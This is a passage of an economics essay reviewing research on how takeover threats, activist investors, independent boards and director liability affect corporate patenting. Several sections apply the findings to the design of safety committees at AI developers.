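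The other checks are reassuring but not very powerful. A jump in the number of votes at 50% is the usual sign of manipulation. Chemmanur and Tian found no significant jump, but their data are also consistent with one more than twice as large as they estimated. They also found no significant effects at false cutoffs of 30% and 70%, but the standard errors were about 0.5, so these tests could have missed an effect as large as the main result.

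The size of the estimate from the close votes is another reason for caution. Chemmanur and Tian also followed 3,474 companies from 1990 to 2006 and measured how each company's patents changed with its number of defenses. The average company had about nine of the 24 defenses they counted, and each additional one was associated with about 9% more patents the next year. The estimate from the close votes is seven times as large on the log scale.

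Most of the votes were also only advisory, so a board could keep the defense after losing the vote. If half the boards complied, and a vote mattered only when the board complied, removing a defense would have to reduce patents by about 71% to produce the observed average. A vote might also affect managers directly by showing them that shareholders are unhappy. Managers who need to save money can also file fewer applications for inventions they already have, which would lower the patent count without any loss of research.

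There is some evidence that such votes change takeover pressure. *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, a survey of the field by Karpoff and Wittry (2022), cites a 2020 study by Cuñat and co-authors, which found that votes to remove a defense raised both the chance of a takeover and the price premium. A harmful effect on patents is therefore plausible, but I would not use 47% to forecast the effect at another company.

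### Companies that go public with strong defenses

According to Karpoff and Wittry, 92% of newly listed US companies have at least one of six common takeover defenses, and companies that listed between 1997 and 2011 had 2.4 of the six on average. In the 15 years after listing, companies removed a defense in only 1.3% of the company-years observed.

Dual-class shares are an especially strong defense. One class carries more votes than the other, so founders can sell most of the company and still control its board elections. Google and Facebook listed this way, and Google's founders said they wanted to manage for the long run rather than for the next quarter's profit. Chemmanur and Tian cite Google's continued inventiveness to support their view but accept that one company is only anecdotal evidence.

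The economists Chemmanur, Gupta and Simonyan studied a larger group of companies and described the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* Companies that were more inventive before listing adopted more and stronger defenses. Companies with stronger defenses then produced more patents, and more important ones, in the years just after listing. This second finding is hard to interpret because the companies that chose strong defenses were already more inventive, and would probably have kept inventing more than others whether or not the defenses helped. Investors did pay more for companies that combined inventiveness with strong defenses, so they do not seem to have expected the defenses to make managers idle.

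The benefit may not last. Karpoff and Wittry describe research by Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2022) in which defenses raised a company's value when it was newly listed but began to lower it about four or five years later. Young companies often depend on a few large customers and partners, who may hesitate to commit if a new owner could change the company's policies. Founders also tend to own a large share at first, which gives them a reason not to waste the company's money. Both conditions fade as the company ages, but the defenses usually remain. Studies of staggered boards and of dual-class shares have found similar patterns.

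Those studies measured company value, and the evidence on innovation is more divided. The survey lists three studies that found more innovation at companies with takeover defenses, one that found no significant relation and several that found less. It wrongly places Chemmanur and Tian in the last group.

Chemmanur and Tian found that, for most companies, an extra defense went with a lower market value relative to assets. They calculated that the relation became positive only for companies with more than about 48 patents a year, the most inventive 7% of the sample. This correlation has the same weaknesses as other comparisons between companies that choose their own defenses. Still, a leading AI developer is young and does a great deal of research, so it resembles the companies where protection from investors looks most useful.

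### Less research spending and more patents

An activist hedge fund buys a minority stake in a company, usually more than 5% of the shares, and presses for changes such as new directors, the sale of a division or larger payments to shareholders. Critics often accuse these funds of sacrificing long-term research for a quick rise in the share price.

Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, examined hedge fund campaigns from 1994 to 2007. They focused on 553 targets that had both patents and recent research spending. They matched each target with an untargeted company in the same industry of similar size, market valuation and profit record, and compared the two groups from five years before each campaign to five years after it.

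Annual research spending at the targets fell by about $11 million relative to the matched companies, or about 20% of the average. Research spending as a share of assets did not change significantly, because the targets were also selling assets and investing less overall. Patent applications still rose by about 15%, and citations per patent rose by a similar amount. The two groups had similar trends before the campaigns, and a clear gap in patents appeared in the second year afterward.

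The percentages refer to small numbers. The average target applied for 1.3 patents in the year before the campaign, and at least half applied for none. The study again adds one to the patent count, and on that scale the average target gains a little over a third of a patent a year.

The gains came mainly from companies that had been working in many fields. Patents rose by about 26% at targets with more varied patents, while the rise at more specialized targets was small and not significant. Within companies, patents and citations increased in the technology where the company was already strongest and did not change significantly in its most marginal one. The share of exploratory patents in the main technology also rose by about four percentage points, which would not happen if companies were simply retreating to familiar work.

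Targets also sold patents at an unusually high rate, especially patents far from their main business. Citations to these patents had been falling before the sale and recovered under the new owners. Citations to patents that the matched companies sold did not recover. Some of the patents the targets sold were therefore more useful to other owners.

More inventors left the targets, and more joined. Over three years, inventors who stayed increased their output by about one patent more than those who stayed at the matched companies, and those who left also did well at their new employers. But the data include only inventors who filed patents both before and after the change, which excludes anyone who stopped inventing after a campaign, so the results could understate the harm.

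### Whether the funds caused the gains

Hedge funds choose their targets, and they may simply be good at finding companies that are about to improve. Brav and colleagues tried to rule this out in three ways.

First, they examined hostile campaigns, in which managers resisted the fund's demands and so presumably were not about to make the same changes on their own. Patents still rose by about 15% and citations by about 14%, although both estimates were significant only at the 10% level.

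The second test used a US disclosure rule. An investor with more than 5% of a company's shares can file a shorter form if it has no plans to influence the company, but it must switch to a longer one if that changes. In 79 cases, a fund that already held shares switched from passive to active. Patents at these companies rose by about 12% and citations by about 17%, compared with companies where funds stayed passive. The fund usually owned about the same number of shares before and after the switch, so skill at picking stocks is a less likely explanation. But funds may have switched when they learned that the company was ready to change.

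The third test used patents that companies had applied for before the campaign. The patent office takes about two and a half years to decide on a typical application, and neither the fund nor the company controls the exact date. When the office granted such a patent shortly after the campaign began, the share price rose by about 0.3 percentage points more than when it granted one shortly before. Because the two sets of patents were comparable, investors seem to have expected the companies to make better use of their inventions after the campaign began.

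Together, these tests make it likely that the campaigns caused at least part of the improvement. They do not show what would happen at a randomly chosen company, and Brav and colleagues do not claim they do. Activist funds target mature companies that generate more cash than they put to good use, and they avoid young companies that still need nurturing. An AI developer raising money as fast as it can to train larger models is a very different kind of company.

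### Institutional owners

Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales also found that closer oversight went with more invention. An increase of 10 percentage points in institutional ownership was associated with about 7% more citation-weighted patents. But chief executives' jobs also became safer as institutional ownership rose.

Chemmanur and Tian found a smaller relation in their data, where a 10-point increase in institutional ownership went with about 3% more patents the following year. This is modest support, because they included ownership only as a control variable and did not isolate its effect.

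The test by Aghion and colleagues that used additions to the S&P 500 leaves some doubt too. Joining the index can also bring a company more publicity and analyst attention. If these make it easier to fund research, patents could rise even if the new institutional owners do nothing.

### Knowledge, selectivity and job security

The three studies differ in who applied the pressure and what happened to the managers.

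| | Votes to remove a defense | Hedge fund campaigns | Institutional ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | A possible hostile buyer | A shareholder demanding specific changes | Large professional shareholders |
| Estimated change in patents | 47% fewer after one year | 15% more over five years | 7% more, weighted by citations, for each 10 points of ownership |
| Managers' job security | Not measured | More dismissals at first, then longer tenure | Fewer dismissals after profits fell |

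One possible explanation is that overseers do less damage when they understand the research. The votes provide some evidence for this, since patents fell sharply only where analysts disagreed about the company's prospects. The job security of chief executives under institutional owners is also consistent with this explanation, if those owners could tell bad luck from bad management.

The hedge fund results fit this explanation less well. As Brav and colleagues note, most activists are not regarded as experts in their targets' technology, and few announce plans to reform research. The gains were about the same whether or not a fund had said it wanted to change business strategy. The funds may have brought in knowledge indirectly. Target boards added about one more new director than matched companies did, and about 54% of the new directors had innovation-related experience, compared with 49%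 at the matched companies. This difference is too small to explain much by itself. The funds also stayed for about two and a half years on average and often ran several campaigns in one industry, which gave them time to learn what a well-run competitor looked like.

How selectively companies cut explains more of the pattern. The hedge funds' targets sold patents outside their main business and explored more within it. The threat of a takeover instead gives managers a reason to cut anything that lowers current profit and is hard for investors to see, including their best long-term project. The evidence on takeovers is indirect, because Chemmanur and Tian did not examine which projects companies dropped after a vote.

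The timing of dismissals may also matter. Within three years of a campaign, 33% of targets had changed their chief executive, compared with 20% of matched companies. But chief executives appointed after a campaign stayed about 10 months longer than those newly appointed at matched companies, and both they and the chief technology officers came to own more of the company. So a short period of pressure removed some managers and left their successors more secure. In Manso's theory, such security encourages managers to explore, while a continuing threat of dismissal for failure discourages them.

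The companies also differed, and none of the studies separates the effect of this difference from the effect of the kind of pressure. Activists picked companies they thought were wasting money, where more discipline was likely to help. The close votes took place at companies whose shareholders were evenly divided about whether managers needed more discipline. Pressure from the same investor could therefore have helped the first group and harmed the second.

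The findings support safety oversight by reviewers who understand the work and stop particular projects, rather than a general threat to replace managers when something goes wrong. A hedge fund, however, gains when a company gives up spending and patents that are worth little to it, and the remaining research can then become more productive. A safety reviewer has to stop dangerous research, which at an AI developer may include the projects that would add most to capability. Even an expert, selective reviewer could therefore slow capability progress, and the 15% gain in patents is no reason to expect otherwise.

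## The requirement for independent boards after 2002

Directors can press managers from inside the company, as hostile buyers and hedge funds do from outside. After 2002, new US rules forced some companies to give independent directors a majority on the board. Those companies then obtained roughly 20% to 30% more patents, but the number of breakthroughs did not clearly change.

Boards monitor managers, replacing them if necessary, and advise them on how to choose and improve projects. Lawmakers and stock exchanges wanted more monitoring. Later studies suggest that companies' research benefits more from advice, and that boards sometimes give worse advice when they monitor harder.

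### How the rules created a comparison

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Under the Act, only independent directors could sit on a listed company's audit committee, which oversees its accounts and outside auditors. An independent director has no job at the company and no material business tie to it. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also required a majority of the whole board to be independent. Regulators approved these rules in November 2003, and most companies had to comply by late 2004. The exchanges exempted companies in which one shareholder or group held more than half the votes.

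Suppose two companies each had nine directors in 2001. One already had six independent directors and did not have to change its board. The other had three, so it had to replace at least two insiders or enlarge the board. Both had to comply with the rest of the Act, including its costly new requirements for financial controls. Comparing how the two companies changed therefore separates the effect of the new directors from much of the effect of those other requirements.

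The companies that had to change were not a random sample. A company with few independent directors in 2001 might still have been run by its founder, for example, and its research might have developed differently even without the requirement.

It is also unclear how much monitoring increased. According to *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, excess pay did not fall at the companies most affected by the rules, and chief executives did not lose their jobs more often. But these chief executives owned 6% less stock, and the share of their pay that came in stock fell by 30% to 60%. The average affected company also added two interlocking directorships, which link a board to the boards of other companies. Any of these changes could affect research.

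### More patents in familiar fields

In *Independent boards and innovation*, Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017) used the rules to study companies that moved to independent boards. These companies obtained more patents and made more claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. Later inventors also cited their patents more often in total.

The extra citations came mainly from moderately cited patents. The numbers of uncited and highly cited patents did not change significantly. Companies also moved toward technologies that they already knew and that many others were working on.

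An invented example shows how a company's output can grow in this way without more breakthroughs.

| Type of patent | Citations each | Patents before | Patents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderately cited | 10 | 75 | 100 |
| Highly cited | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| All patents | | 100 | 125 |
| Total citations | | 1,250 | 1,500 |

Patents rise by 25% and citations by 20%, so the company appears more inventive on both of the usual measures. But it still has five highly cited patents, so their share of the total falls from 5% to 4%.

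Economists read uncited and highly cited patents together as signs of risky research, because exploration often produces something nobody builds on and occasionally something many people do. Both kinds of patent should therefore increase when a company explores more and decrease when it explores less. Balsmeier and colleagues found neither pattern. The most natural reading is that companies kept roughly the same amount of exploration and added exploitative work, so exploration became a smaller share of their research.

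This reading depends on a result that was not statistically significant, which does not establish that the number of breakthroughs stayed the same. Highly cited patents are rare by definition. If a company has five in a typical year, a gain or loss of one is a 20% change but is hard to distinguish from chance.

Manso's theory predicts roughly this pattern of more output from more conventional research when managers fear dismissal. But if chief executives did not lose their jobs more often, the change in their pay may explain the pattern better. An executive who holds less stock gains less from a breakthrough, and so has less reason to take risks in pursuit of one.

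### Whether companies only filed more applications

Companies may have patented more of their existing inventions without doing more research. New independent directors who could not judge the research might have asked for something they could count, and managers could have responded by filing more patent applications.

The number of uncited patents did not rise significantly. It would have risen if companies had lowered their standards and filed applications for inventions they once thought too minor, because most of the added patents should then have attracted few citations or none. Balsmeier and colleagues also found that companies made more claims in total, whereas splitting each invention into several patents would have spread the same claims over more documents.

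Neither test is decisive. A company may have kept a stock of moderately useful inventions secret, and patenting them would add to the middle of the range. Those inventions would also be mostly in familiar fields. The rise in citations is ambiguous too, because a patent in a crowded field has more later patents around it that could cite it, so it can collect more citations than an equally good invention in a less crowded field.

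More filing could explain part of the increase, but probably not all. The estimate of 20% to 30% is best treated as an upper limit on how much useful research the new boards added.

### Conflicting results for the whole Act

Other researchers disagree about whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act increased or reduced corporate research. Gu and Zhang (2017) found that companies obtained more patents, and more citations per patent, after the Act. The gains were larger at companies with long-serving chief executives or little institutional ownership. This fits the quiet-life view, since directors would add most where managers were secure and few others monitored them.

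*Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Impede Corporate Innovation?* (2016) reports the opposite, finding that patents and research efficiency fell after the Act, especially at growth companies. Ahmad and Kowalewski (2021), in *Board Reforms and Innovation*, also cite a 2010 study by Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, which found that US companies took fewer risks after the Act and cut research spending relative to companies in other countries.

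The studies disagree partly because the researchers chose different comparisons. Bargeron and colleagues compared US companies with foreign ones, so their estimate includes everything that changed for US companies at the time, including the cost of the new financial controls and the aftermath of the fall in technology shares between 2000 and 2002. Balsmeier and colleagues looked at the change in the board. The Act as a whole could have reduced research even if the new directors increased it.

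Another problem is that Gu and Zhang used the standard US patent database, which contains few inventions that companies began after changing their boards. The database ends in 2006, but many companies finished changing their boards only in 2004, and patents take time to be granted.

A working paper described in *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* re-examines the reform using the details of how the rules defined independence. Its author calls clean evidence on the average effect of the requirement "limited and contested", and the same is true of the research on innovation.

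### Board reforms in other countries

Many other countries adopted similar rules. By 2023, nearly all of the 50 largest stock markets required a minimum level of independence on the board or its committees, according to a 2024 post by Guo and Wang on a Columbia Law School blog.

Ahmad and Kowalewski studied board reforms in about 40 countries, beginning with the United Kingdom in 1998 and ending with Indonesia in 2008. Their data cover 78,272 company-years, from five years before each reform to five years after it. Companies spent more on research relative to sales after a reform. The increase appeared within a year and was larger from the second year on, and there was no sign of it before the reform. The effect disappeared when they assigned reform dates at random.

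Reforms that required independent directors or an independent audit committee were associated with larger increases in research spending than reforms that made companies split the jobs of chief executive and chair. The increase was greatest in the high-technology and health industries.

Changes in reporting could produce such a result even if companies did no more research than before. Ahmad and Kowalewski counted research spending as zero when a company reported none, although some of these companies may have done research without disclosing it. A reform that makes audits stricter may lead companies to report spending they had previously left out, which would look like growth in the data. This could also help explain why reforms of audit committees had some of the largest effects.

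Another problem is that the comparison group can include companies whose country had already reformed, as in the takeover studies that Baker reworked. The results might weaken if those companies were excluded. Even if the results hold, they measure only spending, so they cannot show whether companies explored new fields or worked harder in old ones.

### Boards that spend most of their time monitoring

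Boards with the same number of independent directors can use them very differently. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, measured how directors divided their time. Three committees do most of a board's monitoring: the audit committee, the compensation committee, which sets executives' pay, and the nominating committee, which proposes new directors. Faleye and colleagues called monitoring intense when a majority of the independent directors sat on at least two of the three.

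They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, from 1998 to 2006. Intense boards were better monitors. They were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, their executives' pay exceeded the normal level by less, and their companies' reported earnings were more reliable.

The same companies made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. They also spent less on research and received fewer patents, including fewer influential ones. Faleye and colleagues offer an explanation similar to Manso's reasoning: a chief executive who does not expect the board's support after a costly mistake chooses routine projects. Company value was lower under intense monitoring, and the loss in value was greater at companies that needed more advice.

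The reforms after 2002 made intense monitoring more common. *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the same researchers, reports that 48% of S&P 1500 companies had boards that monitored intensely in 2000, 65% in 2004 and 61% in 2011. In a random sample of 40 large companies, the three committees together held an average of 12 meetings in 2000 and 19 in 2011.

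Committee rules can push a small board into this group whether or not it wants to monitor more. If each of the three committees needs three independent members and the company has only four independent directors, at least three of the four must sit on two or more. Companies with few independent directors may also invent less for other reasons, such as their size. And a board may monitor more because the company is already doing badly, in which case a poor research record would come before the monitoring. The results are therefore weaker evidence of cause than a comparison based on the rules alone.

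They seem to contradict Balsmeier and colleagues, who found more patents when boards became independent, but the two groups used different measures. A company can add independent directors without putting most of them on two monitoring committees each. Neither group found that closer board oversight led to more highly cited patents.

### Friendly and co-opted directors

Directors who advise on research need information that only managers have. Adams and Ferreira pointed out in a 2007 theory of friendly boards that a chief executive who shares this information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. As an invented example, suppose the executive gains 4 from good advice and loses 10 if the board stops a favored project. If the board uses what it learns to stop the project with probability *p*, the executive gains from sharing only when 4 is greater than 10*p*,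 so *p* must be below 0.4. A board more likely than that to stop the project learns less, so it has poorer information for both advising and monitoring.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Friendly Boards and Innovation*, tested the idea on US companies between 1990 and 2004. They called a board friendly if at least one director had a social tie to the chief executive through education or activities outside work. Companies with one such outside director had an estimated 7.5% more patents and 10.4% more citations than companies with none. Companies with more connections had an estimated 11.7% more patents and 14.4% more citations. Companies without friendly boards averaged about six patents, so a 7.5% increase is roughly half a patent.

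Innovative companies may choose friendly directors. Kang and colleagues therefore used social ties at other companies in the same area but different industries, which should affect the supply of connected directors without depending on the company's own research. The results were similar. Ties from a former shared workplace had no significant effect.

Friendly directors could help research by giving better advice or by monitoring less. Kang and colleagues favor advice as the main explanation because the gains remained after they accounted for research spending, and connected directors sat more often on advisory committees than on monitoring committees. But a chief executive under lighter monitoring might also choose bolder projects within the same budget. The researchers accept that their data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

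Research on co-opted directors, those who joined after the current chief executive took office, gives more support to lighter monitoring. *The bright side of co-opted boards* (Nguyen, Vu and Yin, 2021) studied 1,709 US companies from 1996 to 2009. For a typical company, one more co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year. The result was robust for co-opted directors who were formally independent, but fragile for co-opted directors in general. At companies with more of these directors, the chief executive's pay and job depended less on recent performance, which is close to the tolerance of early failure that Manso recommends.

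Companies that had to appoint new independent directors after the 2002 reform usually did so under their existing chief executive, so the new directors were co-opted as well as independent. The rules may therefore have made some executives more secure in their jobs. That would fit the finding that dismissals did not rise, and it offers an explanation for the increase in patents other than tougher monitoring.

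Friendly boards also have a drawback that patent data do not capture. *The Effect of Friendly Boards on Asset Prices* (2025) links them to a higher risk of a sudden crash in the company's share price and attributes this to groupthink. Directors who trust the chief executive may be slow to question a shared mistake, and the damage is larger when the mistake is revealed.

### Directors with different backgrounds

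A board can also give better advice if its members bring a wider range of knowledge. An, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Innovation*, combined six aspects of board diversity into one index and found that companies with more diverse boards innovated more. Differences in professional background mattered most. The relation was stronger at companies with complex operations or more experienced boards.

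These companies explored unfamiliar technologies and obtained more patents that were among the most cited, as well as more that were never cited. Under the independence rules, the increase was in patents with a moderate number of citations. If both results are right, a more independent board gets more out of existing lines of research, while a board with wider knowledge is more willing to start new ones. The diversity result is weaker evidence of causation, because a company planning to enter new fields has good reason to recruit directors who know them.

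Kang and colleagues cite interviews with directors and executives at four drug companies that illustrate such advice. Directors suggested new approaches to a disease, discussed the scientific literature and said which areas looked fruitful in their own experience. A director who knows only accounting or law could contribute little to these conversations.

*Board Networks and Corporate Innovation* reports that well-connected boards also increase the amount and quality of innovation, especially at companies that need more advice. To test whether the connections cause the increase, it uses the deaths and retirements of directors and the new listing rules. If those rules gave companies better-connected boards, connections could account for some of the patents that Balsmeier and colleagues associate with board independence.

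### Whether a safety committee monitors or advises

An AI developer's safety committee has the powers of a monitor. OpenAI's, for example, can delay a release without management's agreement. But safety committees judge the risk of particular models, while the committees that Faleye and colleagues studied judged the chief executive's pay and performance and the company's accounts. An executive could have a safe job and generous pay for long-term success and still face a strict safety committee, so safety oversight need not create the fear of dismissal that may have reduced research under intense monitoring.

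Safety committees are likely to face the same information problem. A committee depends on the company's researchers to learn what a model can do, and they may report less if each worrying result leads to a delay. In the theory of friendly boards, the remedy is a more lenient board. Leniency would defeat the purpose of a safety committee, so it makes more sense to reduce the committee's dependence on what managers choose to share. The committee could require certain tests before each decision and hear directly from outside evaluators.

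A committee can still do part of an adviser's work if it sees plans before training begins. It can then suggest a safer way to run an experiment, so the research can go ahead in a different form. Once the model is finished, the committee can do little more than approve, delay or refuse it. Early review requires directors who understand the technology and have time for it. Giving the job to people who already sit on two monitoring committees would repeat the arrangement that was associated with weaker research.

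Some board features that helped research in these studies would weaken safety oversight. Co-opted directors tolerate failure, but safety committee members who owe their seats to the chief executive may also tolerate risks they should stop. Professional diversity seems a better feature to copy, since it broadens a committee's knowledge without making it more loyal to management.

The shift toward familiar research may also affect AI differently. In patent data, a company that builds on known methods looks less likely to produce a breakthrough. But AI developers have made much of their progress by applying known methods with more computing power and data. Oversight that discouraged unfamiliar research could therefore leave capability progress unchanged for some years, or even speed it up, then slow it if the known methods stopped delivering gains.

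## Laws that changed directors' risk of losing their seats or being sued

Two sets of state laws changed the personal risks directors faced, rather than who sat on the board as the independence rules did. After majority voting laws made directors easier to vote out, companies obtained about 7% fewer patents, with the drop mainly in exploratory patents. After universal demand laws made directors and managers harder to sue, companies spent more on research and explored more new fields. Both results suggest that personal risk makes directors and managers more cautious about research, although it is doubtful that universal demand laws reduced this risk by much.

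The reasons directors are punished matter for safety oversight, because a director who could be sued for ignoring a danger has different incentives from one who could be sued over a failed project.

### Making directors easier to vote out

US companies traditionally elected directors by plurality, so the candidate with the most votes won. Because most of these elections have only one candidate per seat, a single vote in favor was enough to win, however many shareholders withheld theirs. Under majority voting, a director needs more votes for than against.

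Before 2006, shareholders could propose majority voting, but boards could undo the change. In 2006 Delaware, California and Florida passed laws that stopped boards from reversing a voting rule their shareholders had adopted. Seven more states and the District of Columbia followed by 2013. By then about 90% of S&P 500 companies had majority voting or a policy that directors who failed to win a majority must resign, up from 10% in 2004. At Quest Software, a California company that adopted majority voting in 2007, an independent director lost their seat the following year with 47.9 million votes for and 49.7 million against.

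*Director Job Security and Corporate Innovation* (Hsu, Lü and colleagues, 2024) compared companies incorporated in these places with those incorporated elsewhere from 2003 to 2018. After the laws, affected companies applied for about 6.7% fewer patents, and their patents received 7.8% fewer citations in total. Exploratory patents fell by 5.2%, while exploitative patents did not change significantly. The fall in patents began a year after the law and grew over time.

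This is close to what Manso's theory predicts when the people choosing projects fear dismissal. Unlike after the independence rules, companies did not gain patents in familiar fields to offset the exploratory work they lost.

Other changes also look like short-termism. Research spending, which averaged about 5% of assets, fell by 0.2 percentage points. Companies became about four percentage points less likely to miss analysts' earnings forecasts, and their new patents fell in total value, as measured by share price reactions.

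The losses are small for most companies. The average company applied for 8.5 patents a year, so a 6.7% loss is a little over half a patent a year, and at least half of the company-years had no patents. Among companies with at least one patent during the period, the estimated fall was about 12%.

### How much the risk to directors changed

Hsu and colleagues checked that the laws made directors' jobs less secure. Departures became 151% more sensitive to poor profits and 67% more sensitive to poor share returns.

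Those percentages start from a low base. When a company's profit fell short of its industry's by 10% of assets, the share of outside directors who left the next year rose by about 0.5 percentage points before the laws and about 1.3 points after. In a typical year, 27% of outside directors left for any reason, and the laws did not change that average. This is a small increase in risk to explain a 12% fall in patents at companies that do research, though directors may still fear a humiliating vote that never happens.

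The estimate also depends heavily on Delaware companies, which account for about half of the observations. Without them, the fall in patents is 4.3% instead of 6.7%. Many technology companies incorporate in Delaware, and the state's law took effect shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. The main analysis allows trends to differ by headquarters region but not by industry. If patenting slowed in industries that are more common among Delaware companies, some of that slowdown could appear as an effect of the law.

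Several checks suggest that the effect is real. The two groups of companies had similar trends before the laws. The result also held at companies whose directors did not change, so new directors with different views do not explain it. When Hsu and colleagues assigned random dates to the states' laws, the estimates were much smaller than the one based on the actual dates.

### Directors' advice and their monitoring

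Insecure directors could reduce innovation by advising managers to choose safer projects, or by monitoring managers less and letting them work less hard. Hsu and colleagues inferred what directors did from which companies lost the most patents, rather than observing it directly.

Patents fell about twice as much at companies whose chief executives had less experience in the industry. This is consistent with directors' advice having become more cautious, since inexperienced chief executives rely on advice most. If directors had instead monitored managers less, patents should have fallen most where managers were most inclined to avoid effort. To measure that inclination, the researchers counted how many of six provisions protecting managers each company had, such as poison pills and staggered boards. Patents fell about as much at companies with many of these provisions as at companies with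 few.

| Companies | Coefficient on patents |
|---|---|
| All companies | −0.067 |
| Experienced chief executive | −0.047 |
| Inexperienced chief executive | −0.099 |
| Few protections for managers | −0.058 |
| Many protections for managers | −0.053 |
| Investors with less expertise in innovation | −0.099 |
| Investors with more expertise in innovation | −0.035 |

A coefficient of −0.067 means roughly 6.7% fewer patents.

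The evidence that directors' advice explains the effect is stronger than the evidence that monitoring does not. The difference between companies with many and few takeover defenses has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.035, half the size of the main effect, so a moderate change in monitoring could have gone undetected. Takeover defenses are also a poor measure of laziness, since companies adopt them for many reasons. An inexperienced chief executive may also be more anxious about a nervous board, which would reduce exploration even if the directors' advice stayed the same.

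Hsu and colleagues rated each institutional investor's expertise by how often later inventors cited the patents of the companies in its portfolio. The loss of patents was about a third as large at companies whose investors rated highly as at other companies. Directors may have less to fear from a failed project if the shareholders who vote on their seats can tell a reasonable gamble from a mistake. This agrees with what Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales found for chief executives under institutional owners. But holding shares in inventive companies does not prove that an investor understands research, and these investors may have picked companies that would have kept inventing anyway.

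### Making directors harder to sue

Shareholders can also sue directors or managers on the company's behalf for harming it. In these derivative suits, any damages go to the company. The shareholder normally has to ask the board to act first. Boards almost always refuse, because their own members are usually the targets, and courts then tend to respect the refusal. To avoid this, shareholders argue that asking would be futile.

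Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to act before they sue on the company's behalf, even if they believe asking would be futile. Lin, Liu and Manso (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, studied 4,526 US companies from 1976 to 2006 to see how the laws affected research. They write that managers facing less risk of a suit might neglect research, or might feel freer to try projects that could fail.

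The results favored the second possibility. The table gives the estimated changes in the January 2018 draft.

| Outcome | Change after a universal demand law |
|---|---|
| Research spending | Up by 1.0% to 1.2% of assets, from an average of 7.9% |
| All patents | No significant change |
| Exploratory patents | Up 9.7% to 11.7% |
| Patents in technologies new to the company | Up 6.6% to 7.4% |
| Patents among the 10% most cited in their field and year | Up 3.2% to 3.7% |

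The published version of *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* used a matched sample and reached the same conclusions.

Companies spent more without obtaining more patents, but the mix shifted toward new fields and highly cited work. Because exploration often fails, the extra spending does not necessarily mean they became less efficient. The gain in highly cited patents was small in absolute terms, at an estimated less than 0.1 a year for the average company, which had about one such patent a year.

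The effects were larger in industries with volatile share prices, where shareholders sue more often. Research spending rose by 2.2% of assets in those industries and did not change significantly in the others. This pattern is consistent with a real effect of lawsuits, but volatile industries include much of high technology, where research was growing quickly for other reasons.

### Doubts about universal demand laws

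The laws could have affected research only if they changed the risk of being sued, or at least managers' beliefs about it. Lin and colleagues found that derivative suits fell by about 18% to 21% after a law passed. But their lawsuit data began in 2000, so only five of the 23 states contributed to that test.

Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, collected derivative suits from 1996 to 2015 and found that universal demand laws had no meaningful effect on them. Toynbee (2021), one of the four researchers, gave some reasons in a Harvard Law School blog post with the same title. Derivative suits were rare both before and after the laws in the states that passed them, and some of those states did not enforce the requirement. A shareholder could still go to court and argue that the board had been wrong to refuse. States also usually passed these laws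 as part of a wider revision of their corporate law, so other rules changed at the same time.

In *Identifying Corporate Governance Effects*, Ahn, Patatoukas and Davidoff Solomon examined an earlier finding that companies adopted more takeover defenses once the laws made their directors harder to sue. Only 20 of the 110 affected companies appeared to have added any, for a total of 23 new defenses. Company filings showed that 16 of the 23 dated from at least a year before the law. The database used in the earlier research had missed this because it was based on surveys taken years apart. The 20 companies had also trailed the market by as much as 38% over the two years before they added the defenses, and those poor returns are a more likely reason for adopting them than the law.

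Ahn and colleagues did not examine patents, so they do not directly refute Lin and colleagues. Patent applications also have exact dates, which makes the same mistake less likely. The finding on lawsuits is a more serious problem, because if the laws did not change the risk of being sued, that risk could hardly explain a change in research. However, Ahn and colleagues suggest that weak suits may have declined while sound ones increased, leaving the total unchanged. Research may also have changed because managers felt safer than they were.

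Some evidence indicates that the laws did change behavior. Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that after the laws, insiders made more profitable trades in their own companies' shares and sold more before bad earnings news, which is hard to explain if nobody noticed the legal change. But the study relies on the same differences between states, so it is open to the problems already seen in the takeover studies. It is therefore plausible that universal demand laws increased exploration, but the evidence is weaker than its statistical precision suggests.

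### Class actions against successful inventors

Shareholders can also sue for their own losses. In a securities class action, a group of shareholders claims that the company misled investors and that they overpaid for its shares. Universal demand laws do not cover these suits, so the suits offer a separate test.

*Attracting the Sharks* (Kempf and Spalt, 2020) found that companies with more valuable newly granted patents were more likely to face weak class actions, defined as those that ended in dismissal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that value raised the chance of a weak suit by 0.34 percentage points, from an average of 1.0%. Research spending did not predict weak suits. Between 1996 and 2011, 56% of listed companies had a one-day share price fall of at least 10% in an average year, but only 2% of those companies faced a class action. These findings don't fit the common view that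 inventive companies attract class actions because their projects fail and their share prices collapse.

Kempf and Spalt argue that successful inventors are profitable to sue because they are hiring, raising money and launching products, so a lawsuit costs them more and they have more reason to settle. Around the time a weak suit was filed, inventive companies' shares fell by 2.8%, about one percentage point more than those of companies without new patents. The shares recovered at most a third of that loss when the court dismissed the case. These suits seem to burden companies that have innovated successfully, as a safety committee's decisions often would.

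Kempf and Spalt used changes in which judges sat on federal appeals courts to test whether companies invent less when they expect more lawsuits. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents tend to be less friendly to business, so companies face more risk from lawsuits when these judges are more likely to hold the majority on a three-judge panel. When that chance rose by a third, companies filed about 14% fewer patents by the fifth year.

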